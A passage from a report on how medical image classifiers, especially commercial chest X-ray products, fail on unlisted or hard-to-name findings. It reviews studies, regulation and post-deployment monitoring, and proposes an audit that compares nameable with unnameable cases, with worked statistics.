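All these studies also depend on someone being able to describe the subgroup. A radiologist could label drains because they are easy to recognise and have an agreed name, and Olesen and colleagues could count ECG wires without being radiologists. A clustering program may group images by a texture that has no name, but a person who can't see what the images have in common can't write a rule for labelling the rest of the test set. Olesen and colleagues point out that some harmful cues may not be visible to people at all.

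Finer test labels also do not add to the findings a model can report. Dividing effusion cases by whether there is air in the mediastinum would show whether a model still detects the effusion when air is present, but the model could not report the air itself.

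## Commercial products and clinical use

A hospital that buys a medical image classifier usually cannot retrain it or examine its internal features. It receives a finished program with a fixed list of findings, a threshold set by the developer, and the developer's own accuracy figures. The lists differ widely in length. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) lists ten findings for Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a product developed for adults. They include air in the abdomen but not in the mediastinum. Annalise CXR, an Australian product, reports 124 findings.

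### A hospital tests a triage program

Trillium Health Partners, a group of community hospitals in Ontario, was considering a program that would move abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla et al., 2022) describes how researchers from the hospital group and nearby universities tested the program before deployment. The developer, which the paper does not name, had no role in the study's design or analysis. The program looks for ten conditions of the lungs, pleura and mediastinum, but its main output is a single label, normal or abnormal.

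The team collected the 250 most recent frontal X-rays and added 160 that they had selected as difficult or important.

| Test images | Number | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | – | 95.9% |
| Recent X-rays | 250 | 75.2% (66.8–82.4) |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% (36.1–68.5) |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% (27.2–72.8) |
| A single finding | 20 | 50.0% (27.2–72.8) |
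| Pneumothorax with a drain | 20 | 60.0% (36.0–80.9) |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 20 | 60.0% (36.0–80.9) |

Specificity on the recent X-rays was 82.9%, compared with the developer's 93.4%. According to the paper's abstract, sensitivity was 43.4 percentage points below the developer's figure for critical findings and 45.9 points below it for unusual ones. The abstract gives these differences as percentages, so they are easy to mistake for sensitivities.

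The new hospital may explain only part of the drop. Sanayei and colleagues counted any abnormality as positive, whereas the developer had built the program for ten conditions. They found the unusual cases by searching reports for words such as "bullet", "mastectomy" and "herniation", and some of those patients may have had none of the ten. If the developer's own test counted only the ten conditions, part of the difference comes from a broader definition of "abnormal". The broader definition is more relevant to triage, because an abnormal film that the program labels normal goes to the back of the queue even if the abnormality is not one of the ten.

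A radiologist then reviewed the errors. The most serious was a missed pneumomediastinum, which the woman with the torn oesophagus also had. It was obvious on the film, but the product classified the film as normal, as did three research models that the team had trained on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14. The research models had no label for pneumomediastinum. The product's ten conditions included some in the mediastinum, but the paper does not list them, so pneumomediastinum may or may not have been one of them.

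The product did better on another rare case, flagging a heart on the right side of the chest that all three research models missed. Because it gives only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the misplaced heart or something else triggered the flag.

The program's sensitivity for pneumothorax was the same on films with and without a chest drain, so the test found no evidence that it used drains as a shortcut. But each group had only 20 films, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The program also flags films for any abnormality, so it could have flagged some of these for reasons unrelated to the pneumothorax.

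### A developer tests its own product

Better evidence on drains comes from a study funded by the developer of Annalise CXR, whose products now carry the name Harrison.ai. Seah, Tang and colleagues published the study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, in *BMJ Open* in December 2021. Nine of the eleven authors were employees of the company or on secondment there. Oakden-Rayner, who had helped to identify the original drain problem, was one of the other two.

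The test set had 2,557 chest X-ray studies from an Australian radiology company and MIMIC-CXR. Three chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images, reports and any CT report. The table gives the AUC for simple pneumothorax, one that has not pushed the heart and neighbouring structures to the other side.

| Patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.981 |
| Without a drain | 0.986 |
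| Without air under the skin | 0.983 |
| Without fractures or removed ribs | 0.979 |
| Lying down or semi-upright | 0.968 |

For tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind, in which structures in the chest have shifted, the AUC was 0.997 overall and at least 0.995 in every subgroup.

In the study, performance in a subgroup counted as "non-inferior" if the confidence interval for the difference from the overall AUC stayed above −0.05. That margin is generous, because a fall in AUC from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order. The results would also have met a stricter margin, since the lower limit was −0.030 for patients who were not upright and −0.002 for those without a drain.

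Comparing results on the full test set with results on patients without drains would have exposed a system that depended on drains. About 61% of patients with a simple pneumothorax had a drain, compared with about 7% of the others. At those rates, a classifier that used only the drain would have an AUC of 0.77 on the full set and 0.50 on patients without drains. Annalise CXR did slightly better on patients without drains than on the full set.

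Seah and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the training labels, which covered drains, fractures and air under the skin as well as pneumothorax. A network trained without a drain label learns to detect drains only if they help to predict something else. Training with separate labels penalises the network for confusing a drain with a pneumothorax, and cases in which only one of the two is present provide the examples it needs to distinguish them.

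However, even when drains are labelled, a network can still improve its pneumothorax predictions by using them as a shortcut, unless the appearance of the lungs is already conclusive. Broad labelling may therefore work mainly by improving how the network reads the lungs, so that the drain adds little. The paper acknowledges that the system's high overall accuracy could explain its resilience, and that findings it detects less accurately might show larger gaps.

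The study did not include the obvious control, the same network trained on fewer labels. It supports the labelling explanation by pointing out that the largest drop occurred in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup without a training label. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could also explain the drop. Shi and colleagues, who used a much smaller schema, had found that extra labels lowered performance on the diseases they kept.

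The study's test images came from the same population as the training images, so it did not test images from a new source. It reported no AUC for drained patients alone, the group in which a drain shortcut would cause false alarms. It also reported no sensitivity at the product's threshold, so the share of untreated patients whom the product would miss is unknown. It examined one well-established diagnosis, so it does not show what happens with an abnormality that is not among the 124.

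### Seven products on the same X-rays

Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals and colleagues compared products from seven companies, including Annalise, on 5,235 chest X-rays from one UK centre. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* (2026) reports that 1.4% of the patients had a confirmed cancer with a tumour visible on the X-ray. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, or 15 to 56 of about 72 tumours. Specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. Three products detected more tumours than the radiologists had reported, and four detected fewer.

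These failures involved a finding that companies actively market their products to detect, and some were labelling errors. On a film with a classic sign of lung cancer, three products flagged nothing, while another outlined the right area but labelled it as the collapse of a lung segment. In a different patient, a product labelled a lung nodule as infection. The outline could still draw a radiologist's attention to the tumour, but the wrong label might lead a less experienced doctor to treat the wrong disease.

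### Abnormalities that the scoring leaves out

Most product tests count errors only on the findings that the product reports. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* (López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues, 2024) went a little further in a test of Arterys Chest MICA on 784 emergency patients at a hospital in Madrid. The product covers nodules, lung opacities, effusions, pneumothorax and fractures. Its sensitivity was 33% for nodules and 100% for pneumothorax, though the confidence interval for pneumothorax, 15.8% to 100%, implies that the calculation included only two cases.

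The team also counted findings that the product could not report. About 16% of patients had an abnormality of the mediastinum, usually an enlarged heart, about 20% had other lung findings, and another 20% had surgical material such as staples or metal valves. Each group was larger than the 14% with lung opacity, the most common finding on the product's list. Many of the unlisted findings would not have changed a patient's treatment that day, so the counts measure how much the list leaves out rather than how much harm results. The study does not report how often the product flagged these films under one of its five headings.

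In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a Turkish product that covers seven findings, on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Sensitivity ranged from 64% for atelectasis to 91% for fractures. All the patients had a CT scan close in time to the X-ray, which put the researchers in a better position to find abnormalities outside the product's list. But their reference labels covered only the seven listed findings, and 499 patients had none of these visible on the X-ray.

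Suppose one of those 499 had air in the mediastinum. If the product flagged nothing, the study would record seven correct negatives. If it drew a box around the air and labelled it pneumothorax, the study would record a false positive. The first result scores better, but the second is more likely to make a doctor look at the film again. Evaluations like this one use real patients and finished products, but they cannot show how often a product misses an unlabelled finding, because their scoring does not count the omission as an error.

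Products that rule out any abnormality avoid part of this problem. Healthcare in Europe describes a Danish test of a commercial tool, adapted for this purpose, on 1,961 chest X-rays. At settings that detected at least 98% of the abnormal films, the tool correctly cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones. At 98% sensitivity, it would still miss about 25 of the 1,231 abnormal films. The tool made fewer critical misses than the original radiology reports, but its mistakes were on average more clinically severe. Dr Plesner, who commented on the results, thinks this is because radiologists, unlike the tool, take the patient's clinical situation into account.

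### How radiologists respond when the software flags nothing

In most clinical uses, a radiologist also reads the image and may notice an abnormality that the product misses. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues tested how a commercial product affected ten mammogram readers. The readers interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the product's prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that for the 14 cases in which the product missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the product. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images when using the product.

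Chen and colleagues see this as consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output over one's own judgement. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. That would explain why their specificity rose from 21% to 39% in cases where the product raised a false alarm, meaning they recalled fewer healthy patients despite the prompts. The experiment was a small pilot, and the product was wrong far more often than it would be in ordinary screening.

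*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) also found that readers went along with the software in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding, although using it raised their overall AUC from 0.689 to 0.900. By contrast, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. That result covers false alarms as well as misses, and false alarms may be easier to overturn because the reader has a specific finding to check.

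The size of the effect on chest X-rays is uncertain. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) concludes that readers' responses to prompts vary with the kind of imaging. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* (2026) describes a prospective study of four commercial products. In the study, none of the products consistently improved radiologists' accuracy, but they saved some readers 6 to 17 seconds per case.

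In the mammography experiment, the product missed the disease it was built to find, and missing an unlisted finding could affect radiologists differently. Radiologists who know the product's list have no reason to be reassured about anything outside it, but a verdict of "normal" does not remind them what is on it. A correct flag could also do harm by distracting them from a second finding. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reviews evidence that finding one abnormality makes radiologists less likely to find another, and cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla on the scan. A product that correctly marked the effusion in the woman with the torn oesophagus might therefore have drawn attention away from the air beside it. Testing this would require radiologists to read images that contain both a listed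 and an unlisted finding, with and without the product's flag.

### What regulators require

Regulators can authorise a product for sale without evidence that it benefits patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 34 had links to registered prospective trials and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The evidence for products with a CE mark, which permits sale in the EU, has similar gaps. *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2026) describes a review of 16 CE-marked products in which four of the supporting studies were prospective and none measured patient outcomes.

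US and EU rules both start from a product's intended use, meaning the task and patients the developer offers it for. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) describes testing on subsets of patients as an important requirement for FDA approval. For example, when the FDA created a device class for radiology triage software in 2018, it required enough test cases from important subgroups, including patients with associated diseases, to estimate performance in each. It also required developers to describe situations where the software may fail.

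The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires developers to state a product's intended purpose, assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and keep collecting data after the product goes on sale. The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical products, but these requirements do not yet apply.

None of these rules explicitly requires evidence of how a product performs on findings outside its list. A subgroup test on patients with associated diseases could show that mediastinal air makes an effusion harder to detect, but it would not count failure to report the air as an error. A regulator might consider it foreseeable misuse for a doctor to treat a blank result as an all-clear, but the EU regulation does not prescribe a test for this. Homeyer and colleagues recommend that a test set represent every image a product may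 receive in its intended use, which for a chest X-ray product would include films with mediastinal air. But the reference labels they describe record only the output expected from the product, so the test set could include such a film without a label for the air.

### Monitoring after deployment

Incident reports are unlikely to fill this gap. US reporting rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and a product that isn't designed to detect mediastinal air is performing as intended when it misses it. The developer would still have to report a death or serious injury that the product may have contributed to, but someone would first have to suspect the connection.

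Hospitals can also use a product to check reports that radiologists have already signed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024) tested this at two centres. Topff reports in *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* that radiologists had missed a clinically relevant finding in 0.1% of 25,104 X-rays. The missed findings were nodules, pneumothoraces and consolidations. The true rate was probably higher, because the figures leave out abnormalities that both the radiologist and the product missed.

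Newer products that draft whole reports could make omissions easier to record. In June 2026, the FDA granted Breakthrough Device designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same designation for that company's drafting software in November. The designation gives a developer closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it does not authorise the product's sale. If a radiologist adds "pneumomediastinum" to a draft that lacks it, and the hospital keeps both versions, comparing them reveals the omission even though no schema lists the finding. An abnormality that the radiologist also misses would still go unrecorded.

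## Dividing a test set into nameable and unnameable cases

Most product tests count errors only on a fixed list of findings. To cover other findings too, an auditor could collect abnormal films whether or not their abnormalities are on the list, and ask several doctors what they would call each abnormality. The auditor could then use their answers to divide the films into nameable and unnameable cases, and compare how often the model detects each.

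No published study appears to have divided medical images in this way, so the audit is a proposal based on non-medical experiments, mainly those in *VLMs Need Words*. The nearest medical work is *Diagnosis by Composition* (2026), which withholds diseases from training and compares two ways of recognising them, by matching the image with the name of the disease or with the names of the visible findings that the disease requires. Both depend on words, so the comparison does not cover findings without a name.

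### Collecting cases without using the schema

The evidence used to decide whether a patient has an abnormality must not depend on the schema. Patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan within a day or so are good candidates, because the CT can reveal abnormalities missing from the schema. Basar and colleagues had such scans but labelled only the listed findings. In this audit, a radiologist would use the CT, any pathology result and later scans to decide whether the X-ray shows a relevant abnormality. The radiologist would then outline the region responsible (the deciding finding) without naming it.

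Each kind of evidence over-represents certain patients. Patients who have a CT or a biopsy are usually sicker than average, and follow-up works only for patients who return. An auditor who records which kind of evidence settled each case can check whether the result holds for each kind.

Homeyer and colleagues suggest collecting every case from a set period, such as a year, at several laboratories. But unnameable cases may be rare. If they made up one in 50 abnormal films, finding 200 of them would take 10,000 abnormal films. The auditor could save work by searching reports for vague descriptions, but should not search among the model's errors, because cases chosen for being missed would show a performance gap even if being nameable made no difference to the model's performance.

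The test also needs normal films, since a model that flagged every film would otherwise score 100% in both groups. Normal films have no deciding finding to name, so both groups use the same ones.

### Naming the deciding finding

Several readers, say five, independently examine each outlined region and write the term they would use for it in a report. They can also answer that they see an abnormality but have no term for it, or that they see nothing. Without the outline, a reader might overlook a finding, and the auditor would mistake this for not having a term for it. If most readers see nothing even inside the outline, the auditor puts the case in neither group and scores it separately.

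The auditor has to set the agreement rule before seeing any model output. Otherwise, borderline cases could end up in whichever group makes the model look better. Under a simple rule, a case would be nameable if at least four of the five readers use the same established term, with a list of synonyms fixed in advance so that "pleural fluid" and "effusion" count as one.

Any such rule will misplace some cases. If each reader has a 90% chance of using the most common term for a finding, at least four of five will use it 92% of the time. If the chance is 70%, they will do so only 53% of the time, so the case is about equally likely to land in either group. These errors make the measured gap between the groups smaller than the true one. If 10% of the cases in each group belonged in the other, a true gap of 23 percentage points would shrink to about 18.

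Homeyer and colleagues recommend using annotators from different hospitals, which suits this task well because readers at the same hospital may share local terms. They also suggest consensus conferences to settle disagreements. Here, a conference would have to wait until the readers had recorded their terms, because their disagreement defines the unnameable group.

The auditor records separately whether the schema has an entry for the finding, which gives four groups.

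| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Nameable, on the schema | Pleural effusion |
| Nameable, not on the schema | Air in the mediastinum |
| Unnameable, under a broad schema entry | A shadow that every reader would tick as "Lung opacity" but for which they use different narrower terms |
| Unnameable, not on the schema | A patch of lung texture that readers describe in different ways |

The fairest comparison is between nameable and unnameable findings that are both missing from the schema. Comparing all the nameable cases with all the unnameable ones would confuse the effect of a name with the effect of a training label. A conventional classifier should do about equally well on both kinds of finding if they are equally easy to see, but a vision-language model might do better on the nameable ones because the reports in its training data mention them.

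Nameable findings that are missing from the schema should be easy to collect. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) counts 556,125 findings, including devices, for 172,820 frontal chest X-rays. The ten most common names cover half of these findings, and the 97 most common cover 90%. A schema with those 97 entries would still omit about 55,600 findings, roughly one for every three X-rays. Most of the remaining names are very rare, and 2,453 occur fewer than ten times each. A name in a report shows only that one radiologist used it, so the panel would still have to confirm that others agree.

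### Tasks that work without a name

An auditor can't ask the usual question, "Is X present?", about a finding that has no name. The auditor could substitute a description, such as "a hazy patch beside the heart", but that would in effect be a provisional name, and another reader's description might lead to a different answer. Four other questions avoid this problem.

| Question | Correct answer |
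|---|---|
| Is this film normal or abnormal? | The verdict from CT, pathology or follow-up |
| Where is the abnormality? | A point or box inside the outlined region |
| Has anything changed since the last film? | The verdict of a radiologist who has both films and the CT |
| Which region of this film matches the marked region of the last one? | The same finding, outlined on both films |

An auditor can usually test a conventional classifier only on whether a film is normal, counting the film as flagged if any listed abnormality scores above its threshold. A vision-language model can be tested on all four questions. Matching regions is the task closest to the experiments with bicycle parts, and deciding whether a film is normal is closest to how hospitals use triage products.

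*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) has a scale that could help choose the exact wording. It rates questions from 1, for those that need advanced clinical reasoning, such as which treatment to give, to 5, for those that need only basic recognition. Choosing highly rated questions would keep differences in medical knowledge from affecting the result. These questions may still need a name, though, since the level 5 examples include fractures and nodules.

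### A worked example

Suppose an audit has 200 nameable and 200 unnameable cases, none of them on the schema, and the model must classify each film as normal or abnormal. New readers, who have not seen the outlines, do the same task. For simplicity, each film has one reader.

| | Nameable cases flagged | Unnameable cases flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 184 of 200 (92%) | 138 of 200 (69%) | 23 points |
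| Readers | 190 of 200 (95%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 10 points |

The model's gap of 23 points does not by itself show that names matter, because findings without a name may also be fainter. The readers' gap gives an estimate of that difference in difficulty. Subtracting it leaves

excess gap = (0.92 − 0.69) − (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.13,

or 13 points. The subtraction may remove too much if doctors also tend to overlook things for which they have no term. It may remove too little if the unnameable findings are harder for a model in ways that do not affect people, for example because the model shrinks the image.

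If the errors are independent, each percentage has a variance of p(1 − p)/200, and the variance of the excess gap is the sum of the four variances. The excess gap then has a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 22 points.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the model and the readers saw the same films and probably found many of the same ones difficult. A paired bootstrap accounts for this. The auditor draws 200 films at random from each group, allowing repeats and keeping the model's and the readers' answers for each film together, then recalculates the excess gap. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval would narrow to about 7 to 19 points if the model missed every film the readers missed, plus some others, and widen to about 3 to 23 if the two never missed the same film.

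When some patients have more than one film, the auditor should bootstrap by resampling patients instead of films, as Lotfinia and colleagues did. Their results also show the risk of relying on a single reader. In one test, three readers answered 80 questions about chest X-rays, and their accuracy ranged from 59% to 81%. With several readers per film, the auditor can average their results and resample readers in the bootstrap as well.

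The conclusion can also depend on the scale. Between the two groups, the readers' miss rate triples, from 5% to 15%, and the model's nearly quadruples, from 8% to 31%. The model's extra difficulty looks much smaller in these relative terms than it does in percentage points. The odds of a correct flag fall by a factor of 3.4 for the readers and 5.2 for the model. The ratio of these factors is 1.5, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 4.0 if the errors are independent, so the result is compatible with no extra difficulty for the model. The auditor should therefore choose the scale in advance. Percentage points are useful because they count the additional patients missed, but the argument that names matter would be stronger if the result held on both scales.

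With several readers per film, the auditor could also control for difficulty more directly by comparing the model's results on only those nameable and unnameable films that, say, four out of five readers flagged.

### How many cases the audit needs

An auditor needs about 140 positive cases in each group to have an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 95% and 85%, which is the size of the readers' gap in the example. The estimate of the excess gap is less precise because it combines four percentages. With the percentages above and independent errors, detecting an excess of 13 points takes about 215 positive cases per group, so the 200 in the example are slightly too few. Detecting an excess of 5 points would take about 1,450 per group. Pairing would reduce these numbers if the model and the readers tend to miss the same films.

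A small group of cases can still reveal a large failure, but it gives only weak evidence that there isn't one. The hip fracture detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 90% on 38 subtle fractures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 96%, so its true sensitivity on these fractures could be close to its average or far below it. Homeyer and colleagues recommend choosing the width of the interval first and calculating the number of cases from it, since such tests are usually meant to estimate performance.

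These numbers apply to each comparison separately, so testing every nameable finding on its own would be impractical. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon cite a skin dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, where adequate test sets would need more images than the training set contains. They suggest testing only the subgroups that are both dangerous and likely to cause errors. An auditor could report those subgroups separately and pool the other nameable findings.

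### Finding out why the model failed

If the model scores poorly on unnameable cases, a representation probe can help show whether it lacks the information or fails to use it. The probe is a simple classifier that the auditor trains on the model's activations, using only the labels "normal" and "abnormal", so nobody has to name the finding. The auditor trains it on equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases and tests it on different patients.

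Suppose the probe, at the same false-positive rate as the model, flags 90% of nameable cases and 84% of unnameable ones. Since the model flags only 69% of the unnameable cases, it encodes information that its output does not use. If the probe instead flags 88% of nameable cases and 67% of unnameable ones, the model probably does not encode that information. To match regions, the auditor could use the training-free probe from *VLMs Need Words*.

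The probe also needs controls, because it learns from labelled examples and could detect chest drains instead of the finding that decides the case. Repeating the probe with another patient's film, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues did, measures how well it performs without the right image. Matching the abnormal and normal films for drains removes one obvious cue.

A correct flag can also come from a shortcut. The auditor can check for this by digitally erasing the outlined region and running the model again. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses this kind of test. In a comparison on 507 cases, three systems still reported a lesion in 10% to 11% of the erased images, only slightly more than the 8% to 9% for images that never had one. On a new set of 76 cases, the rate for erased images was 19% to 33%. Erasing works equally well for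 findings with and without a name, but it can leave traces, so the auditor should also erase a region of the same size elsewhere on the film for comparison.

### Planning the audit and checking the groups

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives hospitals a general framework for this kind of work. It has five stages: defining the product's intended use and impact, mapping its risks, collecting the data and documents, testing, and deciding what to do. The auditor ranks the risks by how severe each failure would be, how often it might occur and how likely someone is to notice it in time. In an example audit of a hip fracture detector, the frequency scale ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditor uses the ranking to choose what to examine first, not as a measure of safety.

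During the testing stage of that audit, the auditor noticed that many errors involved abnormal bones or joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. The auditor then labelled every such case in the test set and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. Liu, Glocker and colleagues regard subgroup results like this as exploratory, because the groups are small and testing many of them produces false alarms. They advise confirming each result in a larger sample.

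The framework would provide a structure for auditing nameable and unnameable cases and a list of possible responses, and most of it works without access to the model's internals. It does not divide the cases into these two groups, because its subgroups tend to be ones that someone can describe.

The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to names. If most unnameable cases came from portable scanners, for example, the scanner might explain the model's performance gap between the groups. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, could help detect this. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is designed to search a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which worked only on medical images.

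G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute A, such as the scanner or the patient's age, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The method also corrects this figure for chance. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. When the disease affects the image, the method trains a separate network for each label, so that a network cannot infer the attribute from the disease.

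Drenkow and colleagues applied this to the training images from the 2019 ISIC challenge, with the lesions relabelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Site on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
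| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could recover the original height and width even after every image had been resized to the same dimensions, probably because these attributes vary with the camera or clinic. To estimate how much performance a model could lose when an attribute's utility is only 0.05, the team trained one on images with an artificial mark that was equally informative about the label and easy to detect. They then reversed the link between mark and label in the test images, and the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their links with a disease seldom reverse completely.

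To check the audit's groups, the auditor would replace the disease label with "nameable" or "unnameable". Suppose the groups were the same size, and portable scanners produced 60% of the unnameable films and 20% of the nameable ones. Knowing whether a film came from a portable scanner would then remove about 0.12 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the film's group. The auditor could then match the groups on scanner type and score the model again.

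G-AUDIT can only examine attributes that someone has recorded, and it does not show that a model uses them. An expert has to judge each result, because a real sign of disease also scores highly on both measures. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reports that the work has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

### Subgroups that an algorithm finds

Subgroup discovery needs no recorded attributes. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, to extract features from each image. Their algorithm then sorted the images into 15 subgroups with similar features and similar predictions from the classifier under test. For detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the classifier's accuracy was about 90% in most subgroups but below 60% in some. On skin lesions, accuracy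 was 5% in a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so the classifier must have been wrong about at least 680 of the benign ones.

In a larger study of the chest X-rays, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared these subgroups with ones based on patient records and image details.

| | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
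| 15 discovered subgroups | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 17 recorded subgroups | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

The wide range in sensitivity comes partly from the method. Because the algorithm uses the classifier's predictions, it can group images with high scores together, and that subgroup will have high sensitivity and low specificity. The subgroup with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of only 0.02. Only this subgroup's AUC differed significantly from that of the other images, and AUC tends to be lower when all the scores are similar. The method can still identify images on which the classifier is unreliable, but the range overstates how much the classifier's ability varies between kinds of patient.

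Some of the discovered subgroups matched no recorded attribute. One, with a sensitivity of 0.22, had no strong link to anything in the records. Two others had many support devices and otherwise similar profiles, but sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that such groups may be hard to interpret clinically.

Subgroup discovery cannot divide a test set into nameable and unnameable cases, because a subgroup that nobody can describe can still contain cases with a nameable finding. All the positive cases in these subgroups had an enlarged heart, but nobody could describe the other feature that the images shared. The algorithm could suggest films for the readers to examine, provided that it does not use the classifier's predictions. Setting γ, the weight given to those predictions, to zero would remove them. With the weight that Bissoto and colleagues used, the search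 would tend to select films with particular scores and could create the gap that the audit is meant to measure.

Other versions of the method differ in how much they rely on words. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, add radiology reports and image records to the features and describe each subgroup with words that are unusually common in it. They trained classifiers to fail in three ways. For a pneumothorax classifier misled by support devices, the method correctly produced words such as "tube" and "line". When wrong training labels caused the failure, the method was less reliable, and half of the combinations of data did no better than listing all the errors. Because the descriptions come from the reports and records, the method is unlikely to explain a failure for which radiologists have no term.

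Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, group images with similar proportions of fine and coarse detail, without describing them in words. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation. An auditor can therefore also compare the detail in the nameable and unnameable films, because a difference in sharpness or noise could affect the model without any reader noticing it.

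### What each result would justify

The appropriate response depends on which group has the low score and on what the probe finds.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Good on listed findings, poor on unlisted ones with and without a name | Narrow the intended use to the listed findings |
| Poorer on unnameable cases than the readers' gap explains | Have a reader check every film that the model clears |
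| The probe detects the unnameable findings, but the model does not flag them | Retrain the model to use the information, for example by comparing films |
| Neither the probe nor the model detects them | Retrain with new images, finer resolution or a different image encoder |
| Dangerous cases missed, with no reader to catch them | Do not deploy |

A product with a narrower intended use would report only the findings on its list and never label a film normal. This restriction would suit a product that marks effusions for a radiologist, but not one that removes normal films from the queue.

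A hospital has to refer every film the model clears, because nobody knows in advance which ones show an unnameable finding. Liu, Glocker and colleagues note that a hospital can exclude a high-risk group only if staff can recognise its members before the software runs. In Bissoto and colleagues' 2026 study, one low-sensitivity subgroup consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, whom a hospital could send straight to a radiologist. Staff can identify an unnameable finding only by looking at the film, so the product would save little reading time.

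Retraining may bring only a modest improvement. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained their classifier to do better on a weak subgroup in which pacemakers were common, its balanced accuracy on films with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 films had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance. Homeyer and colleagues advise using a test set only once, so a retrained model also needs to be audited again on new cases.

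The decision not to deploy should depend on which cases the model misses as well as how many. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon describe an imaginary cancer detector that matches doctors' average sensitivity of 95% but fails on a rare, aggressive type that makes up 5% of cancers. It could miss every case of that type and still reach 95% if it detected all the others. A radiologist who knows the outcome could rate how much harm a delay would have caused in each case, and before the test the auditor could set a maximum number of serious misses. Liu, Glocker and colleagues recommend similar limits after deployment, and say the hospital should withdraw the product immediately if its performance falls below an agreed minimum.

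If the audit finds no excess gap, that result is more reassuring when the interval is narrow. With 200 cases per group and an estimate of zero, the interval would extend about 9 points in each direction, so the model could still be missing about nine more unnameable cases per hundred than the readers' results would predict. To rule out a smaller excess, a hospital would have to set that limit beforehand and collect more cases.

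## Where clinical labels prevent a clean division

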